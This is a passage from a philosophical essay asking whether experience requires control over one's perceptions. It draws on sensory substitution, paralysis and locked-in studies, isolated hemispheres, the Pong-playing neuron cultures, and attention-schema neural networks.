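Bermejo and colleagues distinguish three roles that movement might have in perceptual learning. It might merely help, be a necessary cause, or be part of the learning itself. Held's work supports at most the second of these. A sensorimotor theorist can fairly reply that Held's participants had been moving for decades before they put on the prisms, and that the theory is about what people gain from such a history. No one has tested a person who had never controlled any of their perceptions.

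### Seeing through the skin of the back

Paul Bach-y-Rita's tactile vision system, which Carruthers used as an analogy for higher-order thought, seems to offer better evidence because it changes where people experience things. The user sits in a dental chair with a 20-by-20 square of small vibrators in its back. A television camera on a tripod controls the vibrators, and each one buzzes when its part of the picture is bright.

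*Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders, Bach-y-Rita and colleagues, 1970) reports how well people could tell a circle, a square and a triangle apart. With the camera fixed and no one correcting their mistakes, they were still close to chance after 60 trials. With correction, they reached 60% accuracy after 54 trials and took about 6 seconds to answer. When they could also sweep the camera across the shapes, they got every answer right in trials 37 to 54 and took a second or less.

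People also spoke of feelings on their backs when the camera was fixed, but of objects in front of them when they moved it. Some ducked when a turn of the zoom lever suddenly enlarged the image. White and colleagues suggested that experiences seem to come from a stable outside world if and only if the input changes in step with the person's movements of the sensor.

They also corrected their first impression that people could make out hardly anything with a fixed camera. Experienced blind users could tell vertical stripes from horizontal ones quickly and accurately without moving it. But they had to scan with it to judge which edge of a tilted checkerboard was nearer. They were right 83% of the time and took 8.4 seconds on average, compared with 97% and 2.8 seconds for sighted people looking at an ordinary display of the same picture.

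Briscoe (2015), in *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution*, offers a different explanation of why moving the camera matters. When something presses on your back, the most likely cause is an object touching it. But if the pressure changes whenever you turn a camera, that becomes unlikely, and the brain has evidence that the cause is elsewhere. You also know which way the camera is pointing, which you need in order to work out where an object is relative to you and not just to the camera.

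The two explanations make different predictions about what would happen if someone else moved the camera while a reliable signal told the user where it was pointing. Briscoe thinks the user could in principle learn to locate objects, because only the information matters, not how the user gets it. If he is right, acting is a convenient way to get this information, and a passive perceiver with another source of it could do as well.

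It is also unclear how much the experience resembles seeing. Briscoe cites a study in which people trained for a week with a similar device that stimulates the tongue. When the researchers then applied magnetic pulses over the visual cortex, three people who had been blind from an early age and one who went blind later felt tingling on the tongue, while blindfolded sighted people saw flashes. This suggests that for blind users the experience stays partly like touch. But O'Regan and colleagues mention a blind woman who says she sees with a device that turns images into sound.

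The fixed camera is the important case for whether experience requires control, because people still felt the buzzing on their backs when they had no control over the picture. Gaining control changed what the experience seemed to be of, but they were already having an experience without it.

### Images that move with the eye

Even when you stare at one spot, your eyes make tiny movements that shift the image on the retina without your knowing it. In the early 1950s, researchers took away this control over the image by attaching a small mirror to a contact lens, which made a projected image move exactly with the eye. The image stayed on the same cells of the retina and faded within seconds. Parts of it could come back and fade again, and O'Regan and Noë describe reports that the visual field went grey or "blacker than black".

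The image disappears when the person can no longer change it by moving their eyes, which at first sight is what the sensorimotor theory predicts. White and colleagues proposed that people might treat an image their eye movements don't affect as something inside themselves, and stop noticing it as they do the taste of their own saliva.

O'Regan and Noë acknowledge that a simpler explanation accounts for at least part of the effect. Cells early in the visual system respond weakly to anything that stays the same and more strongly to change, whether or not the person's own movements cause it. If an experimenter makes the fixed image flicker or jiggle, it becomes visible again, although the person has no more control over it than before. Similarly, you normally don't see the blood vessels in front of your retina, because their shadows move with the eye. When an optician moves a bright light around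 at the edge of your eye, the shadows shift and you see a branching tree, even though you didn't cause the change.

People still have experiences when the image fades. They can report seeing a grey or black field, and they continue to hear the experimenter and feel the apparatus. The experiment is good evidence that human vision depends on change, which usually comes from eye movements. A person whose eyes couldn't move might still see moving things, or an image that someone else kept in motion.

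### A thermostat that can look around

None of these experiments tests whether control is *enough* for experience. Suppose an engineer gives the thermostat an infrared sensor on a small motor, so that it can measure different surfaces in the room. The wall is at 20 °C and the window at 12 °C. The controller turns the sensor back and forth and records how the reading changes, until it can predict that turning from the wall to the window will lower the reading by 8 °C. One evening the same turn lowers it by 11 °C. The controller subtracts the 8 °C that its own movement explains and turns on the heater in response to the other 3 °C. If a reading changes suddenly while the sensor is still, the controller interrupts its routine and points the sensor at the source of the change.

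This device changes its input by acting, has learned how its input depends on its movements, and uses what it has learned. It also has crude versions of corporality and alerting capacity. It is still hard to believe that the motor makes it feel warmth.

O'Regan and Noë wouldn't say that a thermostat is conscious. They accept that a missile guidance system has mastery of the sensorimotor contingencies of tracking an aeroplane, because it takes account of how the target's image shifts when the missile turns. But neither the missile nor the thermostat uses such mastery for thought and planning. The difference between the missile and us then has to be explained by thought and planning, rather than by the mastery itself.

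The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio made this objection in a commentary published with the theory. They described a robot that plays table tennis using visual input, learns its own sensorimotor contingencies and uses this knowledge to pursue simple goals, such as winning, but not by too many points. They argued that the robot would meet all of O'Regan and Noë's conditions, yet it seems implausible that it has even a modest visual experience. They said one could accept the whole theory as an account of how experiences get their content and still not know why there is any experience.

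O'Regan and Noë treat awareness as a matter of degree, so they can say that the robot has a very small amount of it, or that choosing a shot is too limited to count as thought. The second reply is more plausible, but it makes planning and reasoning the decisive condition. The case of D.F. and the slot also suggests that reasoning is decisive, since she coordinates hand and eye skilfully but cannot use that information in judgement. Clark and Toribio likewise suspected that conscious seeing has more to do with memory and reasoning than with the fine control of movement. They doubted that a being whose eyes moved slightly faster than ours would see things differently, although some of its sensorimotor contingencies would be different.

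Block, in another commentary, called the theory a form of behaviourism. Two calculators can give the same answers although one works in decimal and the other converts to binary and back. Similarly, he argued, one system might connect its inputs and outputs by having experiences and another by simple computations without any. O'Regan and Noë reject the assumption that experience is something further inside the system that produces the skilled behaviour. Block's comparison doesn't prove that assumption. But if experience is skilled exploration together with its use in thought, one must accept that a robot that did both as well as we do would have experience, however it worked inside.

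### Neurons that learned Pong

It is easier to deny experience to a motor and a circuit than to living brain cells. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues, mostly at Cortical Labs in Melbourne, published an experiment in *Neuron* in which cultures of about 800,000 human or mouse neurons played a simplified version of the video game Pong. The cells grew on a chip covered with electrodes. Some electrodes stimulated the culture in a pattern that depended on the ball's position, and activity in other regions moved the paddle up or down.

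The culture received a brief, regular burst of stimulation when the paddle hit the ball and several seconds of irregular stimulation when it missed. The researchers chose this arrangement because of the free energy principle, the theory that living systems act to make their input more predictable. In 20-minute sessions, the cultures hit the ball more often after the first five minutes than during them, though they never played well. Cultures that received no feedback about hits and misses didn't improve in the same way.

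The cultures therefore had some control over their input, because they affected whether the next signal would be regular or irregular by moving the paddle, and they got better at it. Kagan and colleagues wrote in their paper's title that the neurons "exhibit sentience", which they defined as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes.

In 2023 Fuat Balcı and about thirty other scientists argued in the same journal that the experiment didn't support claims of sentience or intelligence. They said such words would mislead people who take sentience to mean the capacity to feel. Kagan and colleagues replied that they had stated their definition and that the field needed better agreement on its terms.

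The critics are right about what the result shows, because the published definition of sentience describes a kind of learning, and the experiment did not test whether that learning felt like anything. The thermostat that learns how its readings depend on where it points would arguably meet the definition too, since it adapts its internal settings to its input. If the cultures are more likely than the thermostat to feel something, it is because they are made of the same kind of cells as our brains, which would be equally true of a culture that had never played Pong.

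### Sensation as a response turned inward

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey gives action a different role in experience. In *A History of the Mind* (1992) and later books, he begins with a simple, ancient sea animal. When something touches its skin, it wriggles at that spot to accept or reject the stimulus. At first it has no need to represent what is happening. Later its descendants benefit from knowing what is touching them and whether it is good or bad, and they can find out by monitoring the commands for their own response. An animal that detects where and how it is recoiling has a kind of summary of what the stimulus means for it.

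Humphrey suggests that the wriggle eventually stopped being useful, but the animals still needed the information. Instead of travelling to the skin, the command went to the place in the brain where the signal from the skin arrived. This created a loop in which the response affected the signal that had caused it. Humphrey thinks that activity circling in such loops gives sensations their strange quality and makes the present moment seem to last. On this view, feeling pain or seeing red is something you do that nobody else can see.

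Humphrey agrees with O'Regan that sensation is an activity. But in his account, that activity now takes place inside the brain, so an animal wouldn't need to change its surroundings, or even move, to have sensations. Bodily action played a part in the history of experience but may no longer be necessary for it. The animal does still have to monitor its own response.

The story explains why sensations seem to be about what is happening to *me* and why they are so often pleasant or unpleasant. But it is hard to test, because commands and wriggles don't fossilize, and it doesn't fully explain why monitoring a looping response should feel like something. Humphrey doesn't think every animal with a nervous system has such loops. In *Sentience* (2022) he argued that probably only mammals and birds have phenomenal consciousness, which would exclude octopuses and fish, even though they explore their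 surroundings skilfully.

### Agency and embodiment as indicators

Some researchers use the connection between action and experience to assess whether a system might be conscious, without deciding whether consciousness requires it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, lists 14 properties that would make an artificial system a better candidate for consciousness, two of which concern action. Most of the 14 come from scientific theories such as global workspace theory and higher-order theory.

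A system has *agency*, in their sense, if it learns from feedback and selects outputs to pursue goals, especially if it can respond flexibly when goals compete. It has *embodiment* if it models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses this model in perception or control. Embodiment in this sense doesn't require a physical body, so a character in a simulated world could have it. This kind of embodiment is close to O'Regan and Noë's mastery of sensorimotor contingencies, and to the ability to distinguish changes the system caused from other changes.

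The thermostat with the steerable sensor has at least rudimentary embodiment, because it predicts how turning the sensor will affect its reading and subtracts that effect. It hardly qualifies for agency, since it has one fixed goal. The Pong cultures are harder to classify because they seem to learn from feedback but have no competing goals, and it isn't clear that they model the paddle's effects. They may only have settled into patterns of activity that the irregular stimulation disturbed less often.

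Butlin and Long's group holds that the more of the 14 indicators a system has, the more seriously we should take the possibility that it is conscious. They don't claim that agency or embodiment is necessary for consciousness, or that the two together are sufficient. They also assume for the sake of argument that running the right computations would be enough for consciousness, which Thompson, for one, would not accept. A shorter version of their method, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2025, still includes agency and embodiment among the indicators.

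Agency and embodiment can reasonably count as evidence of consciousness without being requirements for it. Most of the clearest cases of conscious beings are agents with bodies, so finding both properties in a new kind of system should make us somewhat more confident that it has experiences. How much more depends on why these properties accompany experience in animals. If experience depends on exploring the world, a system without embodiment has none. But animals may have bodies and goals because natural selection favoured creatures that could feed themselves and escape danger, while their experience depends on something else in their brains. In that case, an engineer could build a system with a body and goals but no experience.

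## What do people who cannot act show about that requirement?

A drug can take away people's ability to change what they perceive by acting for an hour, and a stroke can take it away permanently, but they still see, hear and feel. If consciousness required this ability, their experiences should stop. Philosophers who tie experience to action generally accept that these people remain conscious. They reply that experience depends on something that paralysis leaves intact, but each of their proposals is a weaker requirement than the ability to act.

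### Awake and completely paralysed

Anaesthetists often give surgical patients a neuromuscular blocker, a drug that stops nerves from making muscles contract. In the 1940s doctors weren't sure whether the first of these drugs, which came from the plant poison curare, also dulled the brain. According to Curious Clinicians' *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself*, the anaesthetist Scott Smith tested this in January 1946 by having colleagues paralyse him while he was awake. In 1947 he and three others published a paper that includes a timed account of the experiment. The drug did not affect his memory or thinking.

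In 1976 J. K. Stevens and colleagues studied what paralysed people see. Three of the researchers underwent total paralysis while awake (Agaoglu, 2020, *Highly cited publications on vision in which authors were also subjects?*). When one fully paralysed subject tried to look to the side in good light, the scene appeared in a new place without seeming to move there.

*Visual experiences during paralysis* (Whitham, Fitzgibbon and colleagues, 2011) describes more fully what people see while paralysed. Six volunteers received a paralysing drug, and a ventilator breathed for them. The drug stopped all measurable muscle activity, including around the eyes, so someone had to hold their eyelids open. All six later said that their vision had seemed normal, apart from some blurring for one whose contact lenses had slipped and some partial fading for another.

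Images fixed on the retina fade, but the scene the volunteers saw mostly didn't. Whitham and colleagues think this is because the volunteers' heads weren't clamped and the people and objects in front of them were never quite still. The volunteers' eyes still received the change that vision depends on, but the volunteers weren't causing it.

The volunteers also tried to move their eyes. In a lit room, four of them saw the face they were trying to look at as clearly as if they were looking straight at it. This clarity was probably an illusion, because one volunteer who tried to read an unfamiliar sentence could make out only a few words in the middle. Only one of the six saw the whole room move, so Hurley's claim that the world seems to move when someone tries to turn a paralysed eye doesn't hold in general. In the dark, four volunteers saw a single point of light move in the direction they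 were trying to look. Three of them could steer it well enough to draw circles and triangles.

People also keep having bodily feelings when their muscles are completely blocked. In *Air hunger from increased PCO2 persists after complete neuromuscular block in humans*, Banzett, Lansing and colleagues (1990) found that paralysed people still feel short of air when carbon dioxide builds up in their blood. Some researchers had previously argued that breathlessness depends on the breathing muscles, because paralysed people can tolerate long pauses in breathing. In *Respiratory sensations, cardiovascular control, kinaesthesia and transcranial stimulation during paralysis in humans*, Gandevia, Killian and colleagues (1993) also had three fully conscious, paralysed people rate their breathlessness. People usually relieve this feeling by breathing harder, but these volunteers couldn't.

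In 1993 George Topulos, Robert Lansing and Robert Banzett published an account of complete drug-induced paralysis in awake people. Whitham and colleagues cite it among earlier findings that planned paralysis is pleasant if the person gets enough air. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, however, concludes from several studies that volunteers find it distressing to try to move and fail. One of the paralysing drugs produced "a profound heaviness throughout the body", according to *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*. Patients who wake up paralysed during an operation describe horror, fear and often pain, even though they can't pull away or cry out.

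Whitham's volunteers did not describe what they had seen until the paralysis had worn off, and by then they had also been sedated, so they might have misremembered some details. But it is hard to believe that someone who had experienced nothing would later remember failing to read most of a particular sentence. There are few such studies. Schuller, Voss and Barry say in *Awake Total Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers* (2024) that researchers have neglected the subject even though doctors have used paralyzing drugs for more than 70 years.

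### Patients who can answer only with their brains

Damage to the front of the pons, a part of the brainstem, can cause locked-in syndrome. *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) explains that the injury cuts every pathway to the muscles except the one for blinking and moving the eyes up and down. Patients can hold conversations through these movements and are clearly conscious. They also still have some control over what they see, if only by closing their eyes. A few patients lose these movements too, and with them that control. It would be strange if their experience ended then, since losing the last eye movement involves no further damage to the parts of the brain they use to think and see.

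Researchers can sometimes check whether a patient who can't move is aware. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months, meaning she seemed awake but showed no sign of awareness. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. As *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes, each request produced a pattern of brain activity like that of healthy volunteers.

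Yelena Bodien and colleagues (2024) looked for brain responses to commands in 353 adults with brain injuries at six centres, in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*. Of the 241 who didn't visibly follow commands, 60 (25%) showed such responses in brain scans or recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG). The true share may be higher, because only 43 of the 112 patients who *could* visibly follow commands (38%) passed the same test. In 2020, Bayne and colleagues put the figure for vegetative patients at roughly 15%. In 2026, *Can she hear me?* still gave "up to 1 in 4".

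Some of the 60 patients may still have had control over what they saw, because the group of 241 included people in a minimally conscious state, some of whom can follow an object with their eyes. Anyone who passes the test also has some control over their own mental state, because they can imagine playing tennis on request. These patients are good evidence that experience doesn't require visible action. Some people who fail the test may have experiences without either kind of control, but the test can't identify them.

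### From moving to knowing what movement would do

Alva Noë wrote that consciousness requires the joint operation of brain, body and world. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa (2010), in *Consciousness*, objected that people under complete neuromuscular block can't explore anything, yet they perceive. Locked-in patients raise the same problem. Noë had earlier discussed paralysis as if it were the same as quadriplegia, but people with quadriplegia can usually move their eyes and head, unlike people under complete block.

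Noë's main reply is that experience requires knowledge of how movement would change what one senses, "whether or not one actually moves". Kevin O'Regan made the same point by noting that an explorer is still an explorer while resting overnight in a tent. Noë later gave the two positions separate names, as Aizawa (2011) describes in *Noë's Activism versus The Movement View*. The *movement view* is that seeing requires actual movement, while *actionism*, which Noë defends, is that seeing requires having and using knowledge of the effects of movement.

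The reply is consistent with what the paralysed volunteers reported, because a drug that acts on muscles doesn't erase what someone knows. But under this reply, a conscious being no longer has to be able to change what it perceives. A paralysed woman may know that the door would come into view if her eyes moved left, and also that trying to move them will do nothing. She still sees the room. If knowledge of movement matters to her experience, it does so even though she can't use it to change anything.

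To test the weaker requirement, we would need someone whose eyes and visual pathways worked normally but who didn't know how movement affects what they see. Noë thought such people existed and called their condition *experiential blindness*. One of his examples was people who have cataracts removed after many years and at first can't make sense of what they see. Aizawa and Fred Adams objected that these people have ordinary sensory deficits. In *Experiential blindness revisited* (2010), Nivedita Gangopadhyay concedes that the objection reveals limits in Noë's theory but argues that it doesn't refute a close dependence between perception and action. The cataract patients give Noë little support in any case, because someone who sees a confusing blur of colour is having a visual experience, which suggests that they lack an understanding of it.

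A second possible reply is that paralysed people still *try* to move. The experiment in which volunteers drew shapes with a point of light supports this, because their attempts changed what they saw. Whitham and colleagues suggest how a sensorimotor theorist could explain it. If you try to look right and your eyes don't move, the light stays in the centre of your view. If your eyes had moved, a stationary light would have shifted to the left, and only a light moving right with your eyes would have stayed in the centre. You therefore see the light move right.

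This shows that attempts to move can affect experience without involving the muscles, but not that experience depends on such attempts. The volunteers' vision seemed normal as soon as someone opened their eyelids, before anyone asked them to look anywhere. Perhaps they were constantly making small attempts. If so, the requirement would concern commands inside the brain, and a brain without a body could meet it.

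A third reply is that paralysed people once controlled their perceptions, and this is how they acquired the skills they still have. Kyselo and Di Paolo also defend an embodied view of the mind, but in *Locked-in syndrome* (2015) they regard this reply as too weak because it gives the body only a historical role. They understand the body as a system that maintains itself and makes sense of its situation, and they identify embodiment with forms of agency that survive paralysis, which makes their view compatible with locked-in syndrome. But if a patient who can't move anything counts as a full agent, then agency doesn't imply an ability to change one's perceptions by acting.

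Retained knowledge and past control normally go together, but they are different requirements. In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning in a swamp accidentally creating a duplicate of a person. If knowledge depends only on the state of the brain, the duplicate would know as much about the effects of movement as the original person, even though it had never moved. If it could see, past control wouldn't be necessary for sight. If it couldn't, two people with identical brains would differ in experience because of something that happened years earlier, which is harder to believe.

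### When nothing gets in or out

The paralysed volunteers still had working senses. Dreamers have very little sensory input or movement, because the brain blocks most signals from the senses and inhibits the nerves that move the muscles. O'Regan and colleagues say that dreamers still expect to have control, and the dream may fulfil that expectation, as when you turn round in a dream and find someone behind you. That is a kind of control over experience, but it doesn't work by changing what reaches the senses.

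The anaesthetic ketamine can disconnect people more completely. At some doses it blocks signals from inside and outside the body well enough for surgery, yet patients may have vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences. In the most severe cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an inflammation of the nerves, patients are completely paralysed and also lose most of their sensation. They can be so unresponsive that they seem brain-dead, but some later remember being vividly conscious.

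In all these cases the brain can reconnect with its surroundings, which allows people to report afterwards what they experienced. Bayne and colleagues ask whether experience could also occur in brain tissue that has no input from the body or the outside world and no way of affecting either. They call such a case an *island of awareness*. They reason that since experience can survive the loss of input, the loss of output and nearly complete loss of both, it might also survive total isolation. This makes islands of awareness a serious possibility, but it doesn't show that any exist.

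One candidate is a brain outside its body. In 2019 Zvonimir Vrselja and colleagues removed the brains of pigs up to four hours after death and supplied them with oxygen and nutrients. They restored some cell functions for several hours and recorded activity at individual connections between neurons. They found no organized activity across the brain, but the solution they used suppressed neural activity, so the result doesn't show what an isolated brain could do without that suppression.

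Some philosophers would deny that such a brain, even if conscious, was conscious on its own. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (2012), Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli describe the view that perceiving, imagining and dreaming are all ways in which a living body regulates itself, and so depend directly on the body as well as the brain. Philosophers who hold this view could say that the pumps and nutrients were performing the body's functions. They may be right, but keeping a brain alive doesn't give it control over what it perceives.

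A better-studied candidate is the isolated hemisphere. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes perform a hemispherotomy, which cuts all or nearly all the connections between a diseased half of the brain and everything else but leaves that half in the skull with its blood supply intact. After waking, the patient can talk about their experiences using the other half. If the isolated half had experiences too, nobody could find out by asking the patient.

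Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, examined EEG recordings of ten awake children, made before surgery and between 7 and 35 months afterwards. The surgery isolated a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large part of one in the other three. The researchers measured the *spectral exponent*, which describes how steeply the strength of brain waves falls from slow frequencies to fast ones. This strength falls more steeply in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than during wakefulness.

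After surgery, the isolated cortex showed large slow waves, and its spectral exponent became steeper in all ten children. Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children, its activity resembled the deeper stages of non-dreaming sleep, while activity on the connected side resembled wakefulness. Before surgery, activity on the diseased side was already slightly slow, but only as slow as in light sleep. Colombo and colleagues conclude that their results "provisionally" support the view that the isolated cortex has little or no awareness.

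This is the best evidence so far against experience in an isolated hemisphere, but it doesn't rule it out, because people woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams and electrical measures can be wrong about awareness. In awake volunteers under neuromuscular block, readings from a monitor anaesthetists use to judge depth of unconsciousness fell as low as 44, which would normally indicate general anaesthesia. This may be because some of the fast activity such monitors pick up comes from muscles. Colombo and colleagues reduced this problem by removing muscle signals and ignoring the fastest frequencies. The spectral exponent has also correctly identified people who were dreaming on ketamine or locked in as conscious.

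At first, the brain scans look more favourable to an island of awareness. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) found patterns in isolated hemispheres that a computer classified as similar to those of minimally conscious patients. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) studied the default-mode network, a group of brain areas that become more active when people remember or daydream. In the eight isolated hemispheres they could analyse, these areas were still active together much as they are in healthy people. Bauer and colleagues think this network is necessary but not enough for consciousness. Such patterns can also persist in coma and under general anaesthesia, so the scans are compatible with the EEG results.

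Even if the isolated cortex has no experiences, this wouldn't show that experience requires action, because the surgery also cuts the cortex off from the brainstem and thalamus, which help keep it awake. In 2020 Bayne and colleagues distinguished two roles these deeper structures might have. They might only trigger experience, as lightning starts a forest fire that a cigarette could have started instead, or they might be part of what produces it. If they are only a trigger, stimulating the isolated cortex might restore its experience without giving it any control over its input. To find out whether isolation from the world ends experience, researchers would have to study a brain that had lost its connections to the body but kept these deeper structures.

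### Has anyone had experience without ever having had control?

The four versions of the requirement now give different answers in the cases where researchers have looked for experience, or might look for it:

| What experience is supposed to require | Paralysed volunteer | Isolated hemisphere | Cerebral organoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving now | No | No | No |
| Trying to move now | Sometimes | Unknown | Unknown |
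| Knowing what movement would change | Yes | Perhaps | Probably not |
| Having controlled perceptions in the past | Yes | Yes, as part of a whole brain | No |

Cerebral organoids are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. One that has never been linked to a body or a machine has never controlled anything, so if it had experiences, even the requirement of past control would be false. Organoids can produce waves of activity somewhat like those of premature babies, but nobody knows whether they feel anything. Bayne and colleagues warn that comparing them with human brains can mislead, because an organoid might produce familiar patterns without experience, or have experiences that go with patterns nobody has learned to recognize.

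We are unlikely to find a person who clearly has experiences but has never had any control over their senses. A fetus begins to move within about two months of conception, well before most researchers think it could feel anything. Babies with the most severe forms of spinal muscular atrophy may never breathe unaided, but the disease usually spares the muscles that move the eyes. Almost everyone who has experiences has therefore had some control over their senses, so we can't tell whether that control was necessary for experience or just came first.

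A baby's first sharp pain, perhaps from the needle that draws blood from its heel, counts against one strict version of the claim. The baby has moved its limbs before, but it has never done anything to relieve a sharp pain. If the needle hurts, a person can have a kind of experience without ever having controlled that kind. A defender could say that controlling other perceptions is enough, but would then have to explain why having kicked and sucked a thumb should make a needle hurt.

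Most plausibly, early movement helps build the brain that later has the experiences. That would make past control an important cause of human experience, but other causes could produce the same kind of brain. The paralysed people had all moved before, so their cases can't support the claim that a brain built in another way would feel nothing.

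## Does changing one's perceptions from within, by attention or imagination, matter?

Someone who can't move a muscle can still listen to one voice in a room and ignore another, or picture a beach. So a philosopher who ties experience to control can drop the demand for action and require only that a conscious being be able to change what it perceives or pictures through attention or imagination. The paralysed volunteers could presumably do this, and so can patients who answer a doctor by imagining a game of tennis.

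One informal proposal is more demanding because it requires self-awareness as well as control. It says that a conscious being must *know* that it can regulate what it is thinking about, though this knowledge alone isn't sufficient for consciousness. Newborn babies probably know nothing about regulating their thoughts. Dreams are experiences too, yet most dreamers don't realize that they are dreaming, let alone that they could change the dream.

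The requirement is easier to defend if it requires control but not knowledge. Another informal proposal takes this approach to what an engineer would have to add to a thermostat to give it the beginnings of a mind. Under this proposal, the thermostat would have to choose which of six temperature sensors to attend to, based on which had the most interesting data, and adding a humidity gauge wouldn't help.

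### A thermostat that chooses which sensor to heed

Suppose the six sensors are on the wall, window, door, desk, shelf and floor, and all read 20 °C. The simplest definition of "interesting" is "changing", so every minute the controller works out how much each reading has changed in the last five minutes and lets the sensor with the biggest change control the heater. As before, the heater comes on below 19.5 °C and goes off above 20.5 °C. If someone leaves the door open and the door sensor falls to 19 °C, that sensor takes over and the heater comes on. A thermostat that averaged the six readings would get 19.8 °C and leave the heater off.

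This device is easy to distract. If someone puts a cup of tea beside the desk sensor, its reading jumps by 6 °C, it takes over, and the heater goes off while cold air blows in. So the engineer adds a record of how well each choice has turned out. Every sensor starts with a score of 1, and the controller multiplies each change by the sensor's score. If the rest of the room drifts away from 20 °C while one sensor is in charge, the controller halves that sensor's score. Suppose the door is open, and its reading has fallen by 1 °C, each time a cup arrives:

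| Cup of tea | Desk: change × score | Door: change × score | Sensor in charge | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 × 1 = 6 | 1 × 1 = 1 | Desk | off |
| Second | 6 × 0.5 = 3 | 1 × 1 = 1 | Desk | off |
| Third | 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 | 1 × 1 = 1 | Desk | off |
| Fourth | 6 × 0.125 = 0.75 | 1 × 1 = 1 | Door | on |

By the fourth cup, the device no longer responds to the tea. The thermostat with the steerable sensor had to turn the sensor to get a different reading. This device uses a record of its own earlier choices to change which reading matters, without moving anything.

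Whether this counts as changing a perception is less clear. When you attend to the shirt on your neck, it feels different, but when the thermostat switches to the door sensor, the door reading stays at 19 °C. The engineer could make switching affect the reading by having the chosen sensor take more samples, which would make it more precise. Hardly anyone would think the extra samples made the device feel a draught. Selective attention of this kind doesn't seem to be enough for experience, even with a record of how it has worked, though that was never part of the proposal.

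### A model of one's own attention

The scores help the thermostat because they summarize something about its own attention. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks that human awareness comes from a much richer summary of the same kind. *The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015) describes attention as a competition among signals for the brain's limited resources. A flash of light can win automatically, or you can favour one signal deliberately, as when you look for a friend in a crowd. The brain uses a simplified model of the body, the body schema, to move an arm well. Graziano and Webb propose that it also controls attention better by using a simplified model of attention, the attention schema.

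When you look at an apple, your visual system represents its colour and shape, and your attention schema represents that you are attending to it. The schema leaves out neurons and synapses, just as the body schema leaves out muscles and tendons. It represents your attention only as something invisible that has taken hold of the apple and made it vivid, and you report this as awareness. *Illusionism Big and Small* counts this account as a version of higher-order theory, although the schema is an automatic model, not a deliberate thought.

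Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, tested whether a model of attention helps an agent control its attention. They trained a small neural network to catch a ball falling down a 10-by-10 grid. At every step, each empty square had an even chance of turning black, and this noise hid the ball. Only a movable 3-by-3 "spotlight" was free of noise, so the network had to keep it on the ball for ten steps while moving a paddle into place. A second grid, the attention schema, showed the network where its spotlight was.

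After 150,000 practice games, networks with the schema scored about 3.5 out of 5 for tracking, meaning the ball was in the spotlight for 8 or 9 of the 10 steps, and they caught about 70% of the balls. Networks trained without the schema scored about 0.4 for tracking, or between 5 and 6 steps. The information they needed was technically available, since the spotlight was the only clear patch in a noisy grid. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a bigger network, or one trained for longer, might have learned to find it.

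They had wired the schema in by hand, however. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, asked whether a network would develop one for itself. Their network had a spare grid containing a black square, which started in the same place as the spotlight but which the network could move separately. In a game of eight steps, the scores work out like this:

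| Network | Steps with the ball in the spotlight | Balls caught |
|---|---|---|
| Learned its own use for the square | 7.7 | 93% |
| The same network, with the square moving at random | 4.9 | 49% |
| Trained without the square | 3.6 | 29% |
| Square wired to copy the spotlight | 7.7 | 94% |

The square carried some information about the spotlight's position without copying it. Another network could work out the exact position from the square alone 61% of the time, compared with 1.6% by guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the set-up, since even a square that moved at random gave 40%. The learned part still made the difference between playing well and playing badly.

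The schema was most useful when noise was moderate. With no noise, the ball is visible everywhere, and if every square outside the spotlight is black, the spotlight is obvious. A model of attention therefore helps most when a system can't easily detect where its attention is. If awareness comes from such a model, a creature whose attention was always obvious might control it perfectly and have little use for awareness.

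A model of its own attention, or attention schema, may also help an agent deal with others. In preliminary tests, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) found in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* that groups of agents did best when each used its schema as a form of internal control. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) sets out the hypotheses that an agent with a schema learns to judge other agents' attention better, and that other agents learn to judge its attention better.

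### Is the model enough, and is the control necessary?

Wilterson and Graziano answer "yes and no" on whether their network is conscious. If we could put its information into words, they say, it would describe a ball, a paddle, and a third thing that can move and that makes the ball visible when it covers the ball. People describe awareness in much the same way. They think the human attention schema gives us a caricature of attention, which leads us to believe in a mysterious inner experience.

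An obvious objection is that this, like McDermott's theory of robot self-models, explains why we *believe* we have experiences but not the experiences themselves. Wilterson and Graziano reply that we can think something about ourselves only if it comes from information in the brain. That is hard to deny, but it doesn't show that our belief that we have experiences is mistaken. My belief that I have a hand also depends on information in my brain, and I do have a hand. The network can have a simple form of consciousness only if experience is nothing more than having this sort of information, which the critics dispute.

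Experiments on people provide more direct evidence of a link between awareness and control. Wilterson and Graziano review experiments in which something that people don't consciously see still attracts their attention, but they can't hold their attention on it, ignore it when it is a distraction, or shift their attention to one side of it when the task requires this. If these results hold generally, *controlling* your attention to a thing requires being aware of it. But they don't support the reverse claim, which is the one at issue here, that being aware of things requires being able to control your attention.

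Graziano's comparison with the body schema counts against the idea that awareness requires control of attention. Many people who lose an arm still feel it, because their body schema still represents the arm. An attention schema might likewise keep representing attention in someone who could no longer direct it, and that person would still say that they were aware of things. On this theory, awareness depends on having the schema, and the usefulness of control explains only why brains evolved one.

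### Telling a picture in the mind from the thing itself

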